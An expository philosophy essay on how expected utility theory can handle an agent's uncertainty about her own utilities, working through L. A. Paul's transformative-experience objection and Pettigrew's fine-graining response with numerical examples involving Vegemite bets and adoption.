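# Deciding when you are uncertain about your own utility function

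## Expected utility and the problem of unknown utilities

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. In its orthodox version, expected utility theory, the right choice depends on how likely she thinks each possible outcome is and how much she would value it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up the theory in a slogan: choose the act with the highest expected utility.

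In most textbook cases the agent is unsure only about the world, such as whether it will rain or how a coin will land. But she may also be unsure how much she values an outcome. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread, may have little idea how much she would like it, and someone without children may have little idea how much she would value being a parent. L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that decision theory cannot guide people through such choices in the way they want to be guided. Richard Pettigrew replied that an agent can treat uncertainty about her own utilities like any other uncertainty. Whether his reply succeeds depends on what utilities are and what an agent must know about them before she can choose.

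### Acts, states, credences and utilities

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) introduces expected utility theory with a learner driver who is deciding whether to practise for a test four weeks away. Her acts are practising and not practising. States are ways the world might be, and exactly one of them must be true. Here, either she gets her licence or she does not. An outcome is an act combined with a state, so she faces four outcomes.

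She has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the probability rules. Practice makes passing more likely, so her credence in each state can depend on which act she supposes she performs. We write P(S || A) for her credence in state S supposing she performs act A. For any one act, these credences add up to 1. She also has a utility function, u, which assigns each outcome a number that measures how much she values it, all things considered. Pettigrew gives her a utility of 8 for passing after practice and 2 for failing without it. We will suppose that her favourite outcome is passing without practice, with a utility of 10, and her least favourite is failing after practice, with a utility of 1.

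| | Gets the licence | Does not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Practises | 8 | 1 |
| Does not practise | 10 | 2 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by her credences:

EU(A) = sum over all states S of P(S || A) × u(A & S)

If her credence in passing is 0.7 if she practises and 0.3 if she does not, practising has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, and not practising has 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Under the expected utility rule, it is irrational to choose an act when another has higher expected utility, so she should practise. If her credence in passing without practice were higher, say 0.5, not practising would have an expected utility of 6, and she should not practise. She can make these calculations because she knows what practice is like and roughly what a licence would mean to her, so she can assign a utility to every outcome.

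### What the utility numbers mean

The numbers in the table are partly conventional. If we double each one and add 1, the top row becomes 17 and 3, and the bottom row becomes 21 and 5. With the original credences, the expected utilities are 12.8 and 9.8, so practising still has the higher expected utility.

A positive affine transformation multiplies a utility function by a positive number α and adds a constant β. Since the credences for each act add up to 1, replacing u with αu + β changes every act's expected utility from EU to αEU + β. The same act still has the highest expected utility, so decision theorists treat the two functions as equally good representations of the same values.

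Pettigrew compares utility with temperature. If it is 20°C in Bristol and 10°C in Irkutsk, Bristol looks twice as hot, but in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50, so the ratio is no longer two. Similarly, it makes no sense to say that the learner values passing after practice four times as much as failing without it, because the utilities are 8 and 2 on one scale but 17 and 5 on the other. The order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are the same on both scales. The gap between 8 and 10 is double the gap between 1 and 2, and the gap between 17 and 21 is double the gap between 3 and 5.

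"My utility for this outcome is 3" therefore has no meaning on its own. An agent first has to fix a zero and a unit, which she can do by assigning numbers to two other outcomes that she does not value equally. Pettigrew points out that even this much structure is a substantial assumption, equivalent to accepting John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for choice under risk.

### What credences and utilities are, and what the theory judges

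People who accept the expected utility formula can disagree about what credences and utilities are. Constructivists take an agent's preferences between acts as basic. A representation theorem shows that if those preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, there is a credence function and a utility function such that she prefers one act to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. On this view, credences and utilities describe her preferences, and some constructivists think they have no psychological reality beyond that.

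On the realist reading, the agent really does believe and value things to various degrees, and her preferences follow from these degrees rather than the other way round. Pettigrew adopts realism largely because it matches how people deliberate. When the forecast gets worse, I first become more confident of rain and only then come to prefer taking an umbrella. Pettigrew (2015) adds in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that a constructivist cannot justify preferring one act to another by citing her utilities, because on her view she has those utilities in virtue of that preference.

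A separate disagreement is over whether expected utility theory applies only to the choice, as the evaluative reading holds, or also to the reasoning that led to it, as the deliberative reading holds. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, imagines someone who maximises expected utility by taking an umbrella, but takes it only because he follows a rule of dressing as much like Mary Poppins as possible. He is fully rational on the evaluative reading but not on the deliberative one, because his choice was not sensitive to the expected utilities at all.

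### Experiences that change what one knows or what one values

Paul's challenge begins with what she calls epistemically transformative experiences, which teach a person something that can be learned only by having them. Her model is the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. David Lewis made the same point with Vegemite, which he had never tasted. He thought no lesson could teach him what it tastes like. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that having a first child is also an experience of this kind.

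A personally transformative experience changes what a person values, and how much. An experience can be personally or epistemically transformative without being both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* suggests that tasting Vegemite probably transforms people only epistemically, while falling in love can transform them in both ways. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both, and her main example is the choice to become a vampire. An experience only has to be epistemically transformative to raise the problem of unknown utilities.

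### Paul's argument

Pettigrew calls the argument the Utility Ignorance Objection. It starts from the premise that an agent who chooses by expected utility must assign each outcome a value and a probability given each act, then combine the two. Paul counts ordinary people as rational if they approximate this well enough, but not if they leave a value out altogether.

Switching to a rule designed for decisions under ignorance does not help either. The maximin rule, for example, favours the act whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs the values of outcomes even though it needs no probabilities. Paul describes a diner in the American Midwest who plays safe by ordering steak instead of a strangely flavoured seafood dish. She can do this because she has eaten decent steak and bad seafood before. On her first morning in Australia, she is offered toast with marmalade or toast with Vegemite.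 She has never tasted Vegemite, so she cannot say how bad the worst outcome of choosing it would be.

Paul then claims that, in the choices she has in mind, an outcome's value depends largely on what it is like to live through. Her couple decide about children by asking what parenthood would be like for them. She accepts that people can have other reasons, and in the comments under Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), she mentions someone who has a farm and needs more help. But for a couple who do care what parenthood is like, she thinks the experience could be so good or so bad that it outweighs whatever else they know about the outcome. Other philosophers disagree. Villiger's *Transformative Experience* (2024) lists several who think that other values often suffice, and one, Antti Kauppinen, who thinks that the value of the experience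 should play no part in such decisions. I think this narrows the argument rather than defeating it, since the argument was always about people who choose on the basis of what their lives would be like.

Paul claims that some experiences have a value nobody can know in advance. Mary does not know how red looks, or whether seeing it will delight or frighten her. Even if she somehow knew that she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know the value of the experience.

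It is much less clear whether parenthood is like this. Elizabeth Harman has argued that raising a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Amy Kind that someone with a good imagination can build up an idea of it from babysitting. Paul replies to Harman that a person with enough of the right experience has in effect already been through the transformation. That reply protects the definition, but it leaves open how many people who are thinking about having children are as ignorant as Mary. The argument does not depend on parenthood, however, because the examples of colour and Vegemite are harder to dispute.

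Paul infers from this that the agent has no rationally acceptable value to assign to having a child. She might guess, and the guess might be close, but it would be unjustified. So she cannot rationally choose either to have a child or to remain childless on the basis of what having a child would be like, since comparing the two lives requires that value.

The argument is most open to attack where it moves from "she cannot know what it is like" to "she cannot know how much she would value it". Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives a positive experience to everyone who looks inside, though nobody can say what the experience is. It seems rational to look. Pettigrew makes the general point that expected utility theory depends on how much an agent values an outcome and doesn't require her to know what the outcome is like. Paul replies that someone who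 chooses in this way is no longer choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. Her objection is to the kind of choice being made, not to whether the agent can calculate expected utility.

An agent who does not know a utility may still have something to put in the calculation. Paul compares her agent to someone who cannot work out the utility of winning a lottery because he does not know the prize. But decision theorists normally handle an unknown prize by counting the possible prizes as different states of the world, and Pettigrew proposes doing the same with the possible utilities.

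### A bet on toast

Pettigrew's simplest example is a bet on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent wins a piece of toast with Vegemite, which she has never tried. If it lands tails, she loses £1. Giving the status quo a utility of 0 and losing £1 a utility of −1 fixes the scale.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | ? | −1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four cells are easy to fill in, but the fourth, x, is unknown and depends largely on how Vegemite tastes to her. With a fair coin, the expected utility of betting is ½x − ½, and the expected utility of not betting is 0. She should therefore refuse the bet if x is less than 1 and take it if x is greater than 1, which means that getting the toast would be a bigger gain for her than losing a pound would be a loss. She can't work out whether this is so from the odds alone. Pettigrew sets aside agents with some other motive,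 such as a strong desire to try new things, because they may be able to choose without knowing x.

The same gap appears in his more serious example, a person deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. She can have a sensible credence about whether the application would succeed. Three of the four outcomes leave her life much as it is. In the fourth she becomes a parent, and she cannot determine the utility of that outcome.

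### Which readings of decision theory the objection affects

Pettigrew holds that the objection works only against a reading that is both realist and deliberative. Paul says in a footnote that she is assuming realism, so they agree on that point.

On the constructivist view, an agent does not need to know her utility for Vegemite before forming a preference about the bet, because the preference comes first. Provided her other preferences are consistent, the constructivist infers that x is at least 1 if she takes the bet on a fair coin, and at most 1 if she turns it down. The philosopher Greg Wheeler pressed this point in the comments on Pettigrew's post, asking which of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms Paul's cases were supposed to violate. Paul answered that one might say they violate completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.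 The options are comparable in principle, but a person without the relevant experience lacks the concepts to form a preference between them.

Pettigrew grants that if the agent's preference were not even defined before she chose, she could not choose rationally on the constructivist reading either. But he denies that Paul has shown the preference to be undefined. Paul's argument is about what the agent can know, and an agent can have a preference or a utility without knowing it. Pettigrew seems right about the published argument, though his reply saves the constructivist only if the agent already has a preference that her choice can reveal.

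The evaluative reading avoids the problem for a simpler reason, which is that it does not require the agent to be able to know the value of x. Suppose that x is in fact 4. Then the bet has an expected utility of 1.5, and on this reading taking it is rational, whether or not the agent could have known this and whatever her reasons were. If x is −3, the expected utility is −2 and taking the bet is irrational, even if the agent cannot tell that x is −3 rather than 4.

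So the objection leaves much of decision theory intact, but it is a problem for using the theory as advice. An agent trying to work out what to do from her own credences and utilities is not helped by hearing that one of the options is in fact the rational one.

### Not knowing one's utilities and having them change

Becoming a parent raises a second difficulty, which is easily confused with the first. It may change what a person values, and then she has more than one utility function to choose by. Pettigrew isolates this problem by describing someone who knows her utilities both before and after adopting a child. She now values time with friends above time with family, and she knows that adopting would reverse this preference and give her more time with family and less with friends. By her present values she should not adopt, but if she did, her new values would make her glad she had. Even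 with all this information, she does not know which of the two utility functions to use in deciding.

Values can also change without any transformative experience, and the right response seems to vary from case to case. Pettigrew (2014), in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, imagines paying £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a Disney water park, knowing that in 20 years you will have lost all interest in water parks. Here you should go by your future values and keep your money. Now suppose you expect to drift from liberal to illiberal views on immigration, and you can fix today the policy your country will have in 20 years. Pettigrew thinks you should go by your present values, because you regard the later ones as mistaken, not merely different. In a third case, you have to choose between a growing friendship and a dream job abroad that will open up in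 20 years. He thinks your present and future values both count, and that it matters how long you will hold each.

His 2015 paper offers a formal framework for such cases. The agent scores an outcome by each of the utility functions she has over her life, then takes a weighted sum of the scores. The framework leaves the weights open. If she gives little weight to future selves whose values are far from her current ones, she avoids deferring to a self whose politics she rejects, but she may also turn down parenthood merely because parents do not value what she values now.

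A prospective parent may well face both difficulties, since she can be unsure both how her values will change and what the experience will be like. The difficulties call for different remedies, because assigning credences to her possible utilities can represent her ignorance of them but doesn't settle how much weight to give a future self's utilities. In his 2014 posts, Pettigrew concluded that epistemically transformative experience poses no special problem for orthodox decision theory, but that accommodating personally transformative experience requires extending the theory substantially.

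## What it means to be uncertain about one's own utility function

An agent can treat her possible utilities like possible lottery prizes only if she can be uncertain about her own utilities. Moritz Schulz argues in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) that agents can be uncertain about their preferences, and that this uncertainty should play the same role in a decision as uncertainty about the world. Being uncertain about one's own preferences can sound odd, because it seems that people only have to look inward to find out what they prefer.

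Schulz writes mostly about preferences, but his point also applies to utilities, because he counts a preference as stronger when the difference in utility is larger. He also means his point to cover what people want for its own sake. Someone who can't choose between the train and the bus because she doesn't know which is faster is uncertain about timetables, and nobody finds that puzzling. The disputed claim is that she can be unsure what she wants even when she knows all such facts.

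### Preferences that change too slowly to notice

Schulz models his argument on one by Timothy Williamson. Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, a person is in a position to know that it does. His example is someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one moment to the next. He argues that at some point she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

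The same reasoning works for a preference that fades. Suppose a woman prefers living in the city to living in the country by 1 unit of utility. The difference shrinks by 0.001 a day, so it reaches zero on day 1,000, and by day 2,000 she prefers the country by 1. If she knows on day 500 that she prefers the city, then she must still prefer it on day 501, because her state of mind and her confidence are almost the same on both days. If her preference had gone by day 501, her belief on day 500 would have been right only by luck, so it wouldn't have been knowledge.

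Now assume that she can always tell when she prefers the city, and that she keeps checking. She prefers it on day 0, so she knows that she does, so she still prefers it on day 1, so she knows it then too. After 2,000 such steps, we conclude that she prefers the city on day 2,000, which is false. Williamson would give up the assumption that she can always tell.

Schulz only has to show that on some days it is rational for the person in the example to be uncertain which life she prefers. If a person can know something without being completely certain of it, this claim is weaker than Williamson's and easier to defend. It also seems true in the example. If she can't detect a lead smaller than 0.05, then for about 50 days on either side of the crossing, looking inward won't tell her which life she prefers.

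Some philosophers think Williamson's argument has exceptions. Selim Berker suggests that it may fail for purely felt conditions, which may include feeling cold. But a preference between two ways of life doesn't seem to be purely felt, since someone can have it for years without any particular sensation. Keith DeRose suggests that a concept can be unclear to us in borderline cases and still be transparent in central ones. On this view, the woman might be unsure on day 990 what she prefers, but not on day 10.

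DeRose's suggestion is plausible here, and it limits what the argument from gradual change can establish. Around day 1,000 the two lives are almost equally good by her own standards, so she loses almost nothing if she picks the wrong one. L. A. Paul's agents are in a much worse position, because for all they know the utility in question is very high or very low.

In another of Schulz's examples, Katherine is deciding whether to have another child and is unsure whether she wants one. Schulz points out that even if she thinks she probably does, acting on that preference may still be a mistake. If she would want another child only mildly, but would be strongly opposed if she didn't want one, the risk could outweigh the higher probability. She therefore needs an opinion about how much she might value each outcome as well as which one she prefers, so her uncertainty has to be about her utility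 function and not only about her ranking.

Katherine already has a child, so she has some idea of what being a parent is like. Her example suggests that people can be unsure of their own utilities without facing any transformative experience.

One could object that people partly decide what they want by thinking about it. Charles Taylor holds that emotions and the desires related to them depend partly on how a person interprets herself. If so, Katherine may not have a hidden preference to discover, and may form a preference only after she has settled how to see herself. This is a serious alternative to Schulz's view, though it doesn't make her preferences transparent to her now.

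### Preferences defined by choice

Constructivists derive utilities from preferences, and some of them also define preferences by choices. Schulz argues that even then a person can be uncertain about her preferences, if they depend on what she would choose as well as on what she does choose. She can observe her actual choices but still be uncertain about her hypothetical ones.

*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) illustrates the standard method for measuring utility with an agent whose utility is 10 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. If she is indifferent between getting a third outcome for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, her utility for the third outcome is 7.5. Suppose the third outcome is a job abroad. She is sure she would choose the gamble if the chance of the best outcome were 90% and the job if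 it were 60%, but she can't predict her choice in between. She is then uncertain about her utility for the job, and knows only that it is between 6 and 9.

A stricter constructivist could say that only actual choices determine an agent's preferences. This removes the uncertainty, but only because an agent who hasn't yet chosen has no preference to be uncertain about. She can learn her utilities from her choices afterwards, but that doesn't help her make those choices.

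Yoaav Isaacs thinks the trouble comes from requiring agents to have access to their own utilities, which standard decision theory doesn't do. As Villiger summarises his argument, agents in the standard theory decide on the basis of their current preferences, which they can have without that access. Becoming a parent is then a decision under a lot of uncertainty, but not a special problem for the theory. If Isaacs is right, an agent can choose rationally without first listing hypotheses about her utilities.

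This is a good reply to anyone who claims that expected utility theory applies only to people who can inspect their utilities. But it assumes that a person has current preferences to act on, and it doesn't help Katherine, who is trying to find out what hers are. She can accept that rationality doesn't require her to know her utilities and still want to take her uncertainty about them into account.

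Peterson, in *Indeterminate preferences*, also doubts that someone who has a preference must know that she has it and be disposed to act on it. He represents such agents by the probabilities they give to their own choices. For example, Katherine might be 70% confident that she will choose to have another child. He proposes a decision rule for these cases. On his definition, a preference can be indeterminate merely because the person who has it doesn't know about it, even if there is a fact about what she prefers.

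### Three ways to lack a utility

"She doesn't know how much she values being a parent" can mean that she already has a utility for being a parent but doesn't know what it is. Schulz's argument is about this kind of ignorance, which is the easiest kind to treat like uncertainty about the weather because there is a fact about her present state of mind and she has incomplete evidence about it.

It can also mean that she doesn't know how much she would value being a parent once she was one. Randell describes the hypotheses in Richard Pettigrew's proposal this way, as the possible utilities that an agent "may come to assign" to an outcome. It often makes little difference whether we ask about her present or later utility. If tasting Vegemite would inform the agent without changing her values, how much she would value it afterward is a good guide to how much her present values support trying it.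 But if parenthood would change her values, her later utility may be a poor guide to her present one.

Finally, she may have no determinate utility for being a parent at all. Paul seems to think this is the agent's real situation, judging by her exchange with John Collins, which Villiger recounts. Collins argued that Paul must think utilities are something more than preferences, because otherwise an agent who couldn't imagine an outcome could still find out what she preferred. Paul replied that she wasn't committed to this. In her view, an agent who can't represent an outcome in the right way "lacks psychologically real, rationally assignable utilities" for it. And if utilities depend on preferences, the agent has no real preference about the outcome either, because she lacks the beliefs and desires a preference requires.

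This is a stronger claim than saying that the agent can't know her utility. As Pettigrew notes, it would be a problem even for the evaluative reading of decision theory, because no act would in fact have the highest expected utility. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, refers more cautiously to an "epistemic or metaphysical gap" in such choices.

Pettigrew's own proposal, fine-graining, divides each state of the world according to which utility hypothesis is true in it. This works only if there is a fact about what the agent's utilities are, because exactly one state must be true and her credences in the states must add up to 1. If she has no utility for toast with Vegemite, every hypothesis that gives it a number, such as "my utility for it is 4", is false, so none of the states is true.

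She could add another hypothesis, that her utility has no determinate value, but then she has no number to enter for it in the table. The bet on a coin toss is worth accepting if the expected utility of the toast is above 1. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that her utility for the toast is 4, a credence of 0.3 that it is −3, and a credence of 0.2 that it has no determinate value. The first two possibilities contribute 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−3) = 1.1 to the expected utility. If she counts the third as 0, she should take the bet, but if she counts it as −1, the total falls to 0.9 and she should refuse. Neither number is her utility under the third hypothesis, since that hypothesis says she has no determinate utility for the toast.

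The proposal may still work if there is a fact about how much she would value the toast after tasting it. For Vegemite there probably is, because her sense of taste already works in a particular way, whether or not she can imagine the flavour. Her hypotheses could then be about that later utility, but she would also have to assume that it is the right one to use before tasting it. For parenthood it is less clear that there is a single such fact, since so much depends on the child and on how the parent's life goes. She can divide the states further to cover these differences, but each finer state must still contain a definite utility.

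### Whether the known aspects can settle the choice

The agent can avoid these difficulties if her unknown utility makes no difference to which option she should choose. Several philosophers, including Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, argue that this is often the case. Becoming a parent, for example, has many aspects besides what it feels like, and she can know a good deal about those. If they favour one option strongly enough, she can choose it without knowing how the experience would feel.

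We can write an outcome as a vector, a list with one number for each aspect. Suppose a woman considering adoption cares about the good it would do the child, the effect on her work and friendships, and how being a parent would feel. She scores the first two as 8 and −2 and writes q for the third, which she doesn't know. Adopting is (8, −2, q), and we can set not adopting to (0, 0, 0). If the value of an outcome is the sum of its entries, adopting is worth 6 + q and not adopting is worth 0, so she should adopt if q is greater than −6. If she is sure that q is between −4 and 4, she doesn't need to know anything more about it to decide.

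Adding the entries assumes that the aspects of a life don't affect one another, though they can. How widely the argument applies also depends on how much weight she gives to felt quality. If she gives it triple weight, adopting is worth 6 + 3q, which is −6 when q is −4, so the known aspects no longer settle whether she should adopt. Bykvist and Stefánsson call someone a "texture fetishist" if the value of an outcome for her depends very heavily on the texture of experiencing it, and they think Paul's problem is a problem for such people. The label is a bit unfair to those who want to know what a life would be like before they commit to it, but the example shows that Paul's argument works only if agents give felt quality a lot of weight or think it could be extreme.

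Paul chooses the latter, and Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, defends her claim that the unknown part of an outcome's value can always outweigh the known part. In the adoption example, a q of −20 would reverse the lead of 6. Reversing a lead of 60 would take a worse experience, but if there is no limit to how bad the experience could be, any lead could be reversed.

The argument also threatens Paul's own solution, which is that people can rationally choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad. Her critics ask why the felt quality of the experience couldn't swamp the value of discovery too, and Villiger reports that nobody has given a reason why it couldn't.

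It also seems to prove too much. Most people have never had a leg amputated without anaesthetic, so by Paul's standards they can't know what it would be like, yet they can safely assume it wouldn't be wonderful. Philosophers call this the shark problem, after a similar example involving a shark attack. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* (2024) suggests that transformative experiences cause trouble only when a decision could satisfy some of the agent's new core preferences and frustrate others, and adds that people can partly imagine traumatic experiences in advance. Both suggestions imply that swamping has limits. Villiger himself treats amputation as an exception to the rule that an agent must be able to imagine an outcome, and considers it an open question in which choices swamping is possible.

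Even if the felt quality could outweigh everything else, this may be too unlikely to affect the decision. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.05 that q is −20 and 0.95 that it is 0. The expected value of q is then −1, and adopting is still better by 5. If her credence that q is −20 were 0.4, the expected value would be −8 and she should not adopt. So she can still choose when q might outweigh everything else, but she can't always ignore q and may need credences about it. In *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021), Villiger argues that some general facts hold for experiences of every kind, so an agent always knows at least the general shape of the range of possible utilities. If he is right, she can use what she knows about that range to start forming her credences about q.

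His 2023 paper offers a way to control swamping with even less information, provided that the agent wants the transformative outcome. If she knows that the transformative outcomes she wanted in the past tended to feel good, and other people's testimony confirms this for the present case, Villiger thinks she can infer that the expected felt quality, q, is positive. She can then rationally choose the outcome if its known aspects alone are worth at least as much as everything about any other option. In the adoption example, they are worth 6 and the alternative is worth 0, so a positive q only increases the difference. The rule is attractive because she needs to know only the sign of q, not its size. But it won't help someone who is unsure whether she wants a child, or for whom the known aspects of adopting are worth slightly less than the alternative.

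In other choices, the known aspects hardly matter. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts Paul's point for new tastes in safe settings, where nothing of objective importance is at stake. The bet on toast is such a choice, so the agent needs some opinion about how much she would like Vegemite.

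## Turning utility hypotheses into states of the world

Fine-graining lets the agent put that opinion into her decision table. Pettigrew formalized the method in 2015 as the "redescription strategy". Elizabeth Harman answered Paul in a similar way, as did Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. Pettigrew later named the shared idea the Fine-Graining Response.

### The construction

The agent starts with a table of her original acts and states. She then lists the utility functions she might have, u_1 to u_n. Each assigns a number to every outcome in the table, so if she knew which one was hers, she could fill in every cell.

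She replaces each state S with n finer states of the form "S, and my utility function is u_i". Two original states and three candidate functions make six finer states. Exactly one of the original states is true, so if exactly one function on her list is hers, exactly one of the finer states is true.

An act combined with a finer state is a finer outcome, and she needs a utility for each of these. Pettigrew sets

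u(A & S & my utility function is u_i) = u_i(A & S)

The value-under-hypothesis rule is that if u_i is her utility function, an outcome's value is the number u_i assigns to it. This is an assumption that someone could reject, though it looks like a definition.

Finally, she needs credences in the finer states. If we write H_i for the hypothesis that her utility function is u_i, the expected utility of an act is

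EU(A) = sum over all S and i of P(S & H_i || A) × u_i(A & S)

This is the ordinary formula applied to a longer list of states. In the 2015 paper, Pettigrew writes these credences as credences in subjunctive conditionals, such as "if I were to bet, the coin would land tails and my utility function would be u_i". In either notation, the agent needs a separate set of credences for each act, because an act might change her utilities or be evidence about them.

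### Solving the bet on toast

In the bet on toast, losing £1 was worth −1 and only the utility of winning the toast was unknown. Suppose the agent thinks the toast is worth either 4 to her, if she would like it, or −2, if she would dislike it. Her two candidate utility functions then differ only on the toast. Let q be her credence that she would like it. The coin is independent of her tastes, so her credence is q/2 in each finer state where she would like the toast and (1 − q)/2 in each one where she would dislike it.

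| | Heads, likes it | Heads, dislikes it | Tails, likes it | Tails, dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Bet | 4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The question mark in the original table has gone, and every cell contains a number she knows. The expected utility of betting is

(q/2) × 4 + ((1 − q)/2) × (−2) + ½ × (−1) = 3q − 1.5

Not betting has an expected utility of 0, so the bet breaks even at q = 0.5. If her credence that she would like Vegemite is 0.7, the bet is worth 0.6 and she should take it. If it is 0.3, the bet is worth −0.6 and she should refuse.

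Whether the bet is worth taking depends on the utilities she lists as well as on her credences. If disliking the toast were worth −5 rather than −2, the bet would be worth 4.5q − 3, and she should take it only if she were more than two-thirds confident that she would like the toast.

### Applying to adopt

In Pettigrew's (2017) adoption example, being a parent might have a utility of −12, 3 or 10 for the person deciding. The original states are that an application to adopt would succeed and that it would fail. Pettigrew splits the first state into three, one for each possible utility, and leaves the second unchanged.

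This gives four states instead of the general recipe's six, but the answer is the same. If the three candidate functions assign the same utility to a failed application, splitting that state would only repeat the same number in three cells, as in the Tails columns of the bet. The shortcut assumes that she knows how much a failed application would matter to her. In a footnote to his 2018 book, Pettigrew notes that someone with a lot invested in the application might find failure an epistemically transformative experience too. She would then have to split both states.

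For the credences, he imagines that she has asked parents how much they value being one. 30% of them give it −12, 60% give it 3 and 10% give it 10, and she adopts these proportions as her credences. To keep the sum short, he also supposes that she is certain an application would succeed. The expected utility of applying is then

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −3.6 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.8

Pettigrew stops before doing this sum and gives no utility for not applying. If that utility is 0, she should not apply, but if it is −2, perhaps because she would find a life without children rather empty, she should apply.

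If not applying is worth 0, the applicant should not act on the more probable preference, as Schulz warned in Katherine's case. The applicant is 70% confident that being a parent is worth more than 0 to her, but her 30% credence that it is worth −12 outweighs both better possibilities.

The bad case outweighs the other two only slightly, however. The two positive values average 4 when weighted six to one. If r is her credence in −12 and she keeps the other two credences in that ratio, applying is worth 4 − 16r, which is 0 when r is 0.25. So she should apply if her credence in the bad case is below 25%, and it is currently 30%. Changing the worst value from −12 to −9 would also make the total positive, at 0.1. I would be wary of relying on a calculation this sensitive when the inputs are rough guesses about how other people feel. But the same caution applies to calculations about careers or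 house prices, and nobody treats those as a failure of expected utility theory.

We can also drop the assumption that her application is certain to succeed. Pettigrew uses a success rate of 12% elsewhere in the paper. If a failed application is worth 0, applying is worth 0.12 × (−0.8) = −0.096. This is closer to 0 but still negative, so she should still not apply.

### Reducing the sum to mean utilities

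In both examples, the agent could have reached the same answer by averaging the possible utilities of the unknown outcome and putting that average in the original table. In the bet, the average utility of the toast is 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2. Substituting this for the missing number x in the expected utility of betting, ½x − ½, gives 3q − 1.5, as before.

This holds for every decision of this form. For any state S in which she has some credence, supposing A, we can write her credence in a finer state as a product:

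P(S & H_i || A) = P(S || A) × P(H_i || A, S)

Here P(H_i || A, S) is her credence in the utility hypothesis given S, on the supposition that she performs A. It is the share of her credence in S that goes to H_i, so for a given S these shares add up to 1. If we substitute the product into the formula for expected utility and collect the terms for each S, we get

EU(A) = sum over all S of P(S || A) × m(A & S)

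where m(A & S) = sum over all i of P(H_i || A, S) × u_i(A & S)

The number m(A & S) is the mean utility of the outcome, given the state. States to which she gives zero credence add nothing to either sum. The second version of the formula is ordinary expected utility on the original table, with a mean utility in each cell instead of a known one.

The words "given the state" matter when a state is evidence about her utilities. Suppose she thinks adoption agencies are fairly good at picking people who will be glad to be parents. Her credence that being a parent is worth −12 might be 0.3 overall, but only 0.2 given that her application would succeed. If her other credences keep the same ratio, the mean given success is 4 − 16 × 0.2 = 0.8. She should use this rather than the overall mean of −0.8, because she only becomes a parent if the agency accepts her. With a 12% chance of success and a utility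 of 0 for everything else, applying is worth 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, so she should apply.

The reduction also makes fine-graining much more manageable than it first appears. With n utility functions, she has n times as many states, and n can be enormous. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller 2013) treats a person's utility for an outcome as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, and applies the idea to decisions about prenatal testing. It describes each outcome by which test the woman had, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether and how she lost the pregnancy, what she learned, and whether she can have a later pregnancy, which makes 108 outcomes. Interviewers could get answers on roughly ten outcomes an hour, so asking one woman about all of them would take nearly eleven hours.

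If each of the 108 outcomes had three possible utilities, and any combination were possible, there would be 3^108 utility functions, which is more than 10^51. Nobody could write out a table with that many states. But to choose between the tests, the woman only needs 108 means, each an average of three numbers. It doesn't matter whether a high utility for one outcome tends to go with a high utility for another.

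The same is true if her utility for an outcome could be anywhere in a continuous range. She then has infinitely many hypotheses, her credences take the form of a density f(x), and she integrates x f(x) to get the mean. For example, if she spreads her credence evenly over utilities from −2 to 4 for the toast, the mean is 1. The bet then breaks even, as it did when she gave a credence of 0.5 to each end of the range.

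But a mean does not always exist. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 that an experience is worth −2, 1/4 that it is worth −4, 1/8 that it is worth −8, and so on. Each possibility contributes −1 to the mean, so the total has no lower limit. Any act that gives her some chance of the experience, however small, then looks infinitely bad, whatever else it offers. This is a version of Paul's claim that an unknown experience could outweigh everything the agent knows. The result depends on her credences as well as on the unlimited range of values. A normal distribution also gives some credence to arbitrarily terrible experiences, but this credence shrinks fast enough for the mean to be finite. I don't see why anyone thinking about parenthood would be forced to have credences that lack a finite mean.

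The mean is enough for choosing among a fixed set of acts, but not for deciding whether to find out more first. Suppose one agent knows that the toast is worth exactly 1 to her, and another has a credence of 0.5 that it is worth 4 and 0.5 that it is worth −2. Both have a mean of 1, and for both the bet is worth 0. Someone then offers each of them a free taste before she decides. The first agent gains nothing by accepting. The second will take the bet if she likes the taste, in which case the bet is worth ½ × 4 − ½ = 1.5, and refuse it otherwise. The offer is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to her, not counting any pleasure from the taste itself. Chajewska and Koller use the whole distribution in a similar way to work out which questions about a person's utilities are worth asking.

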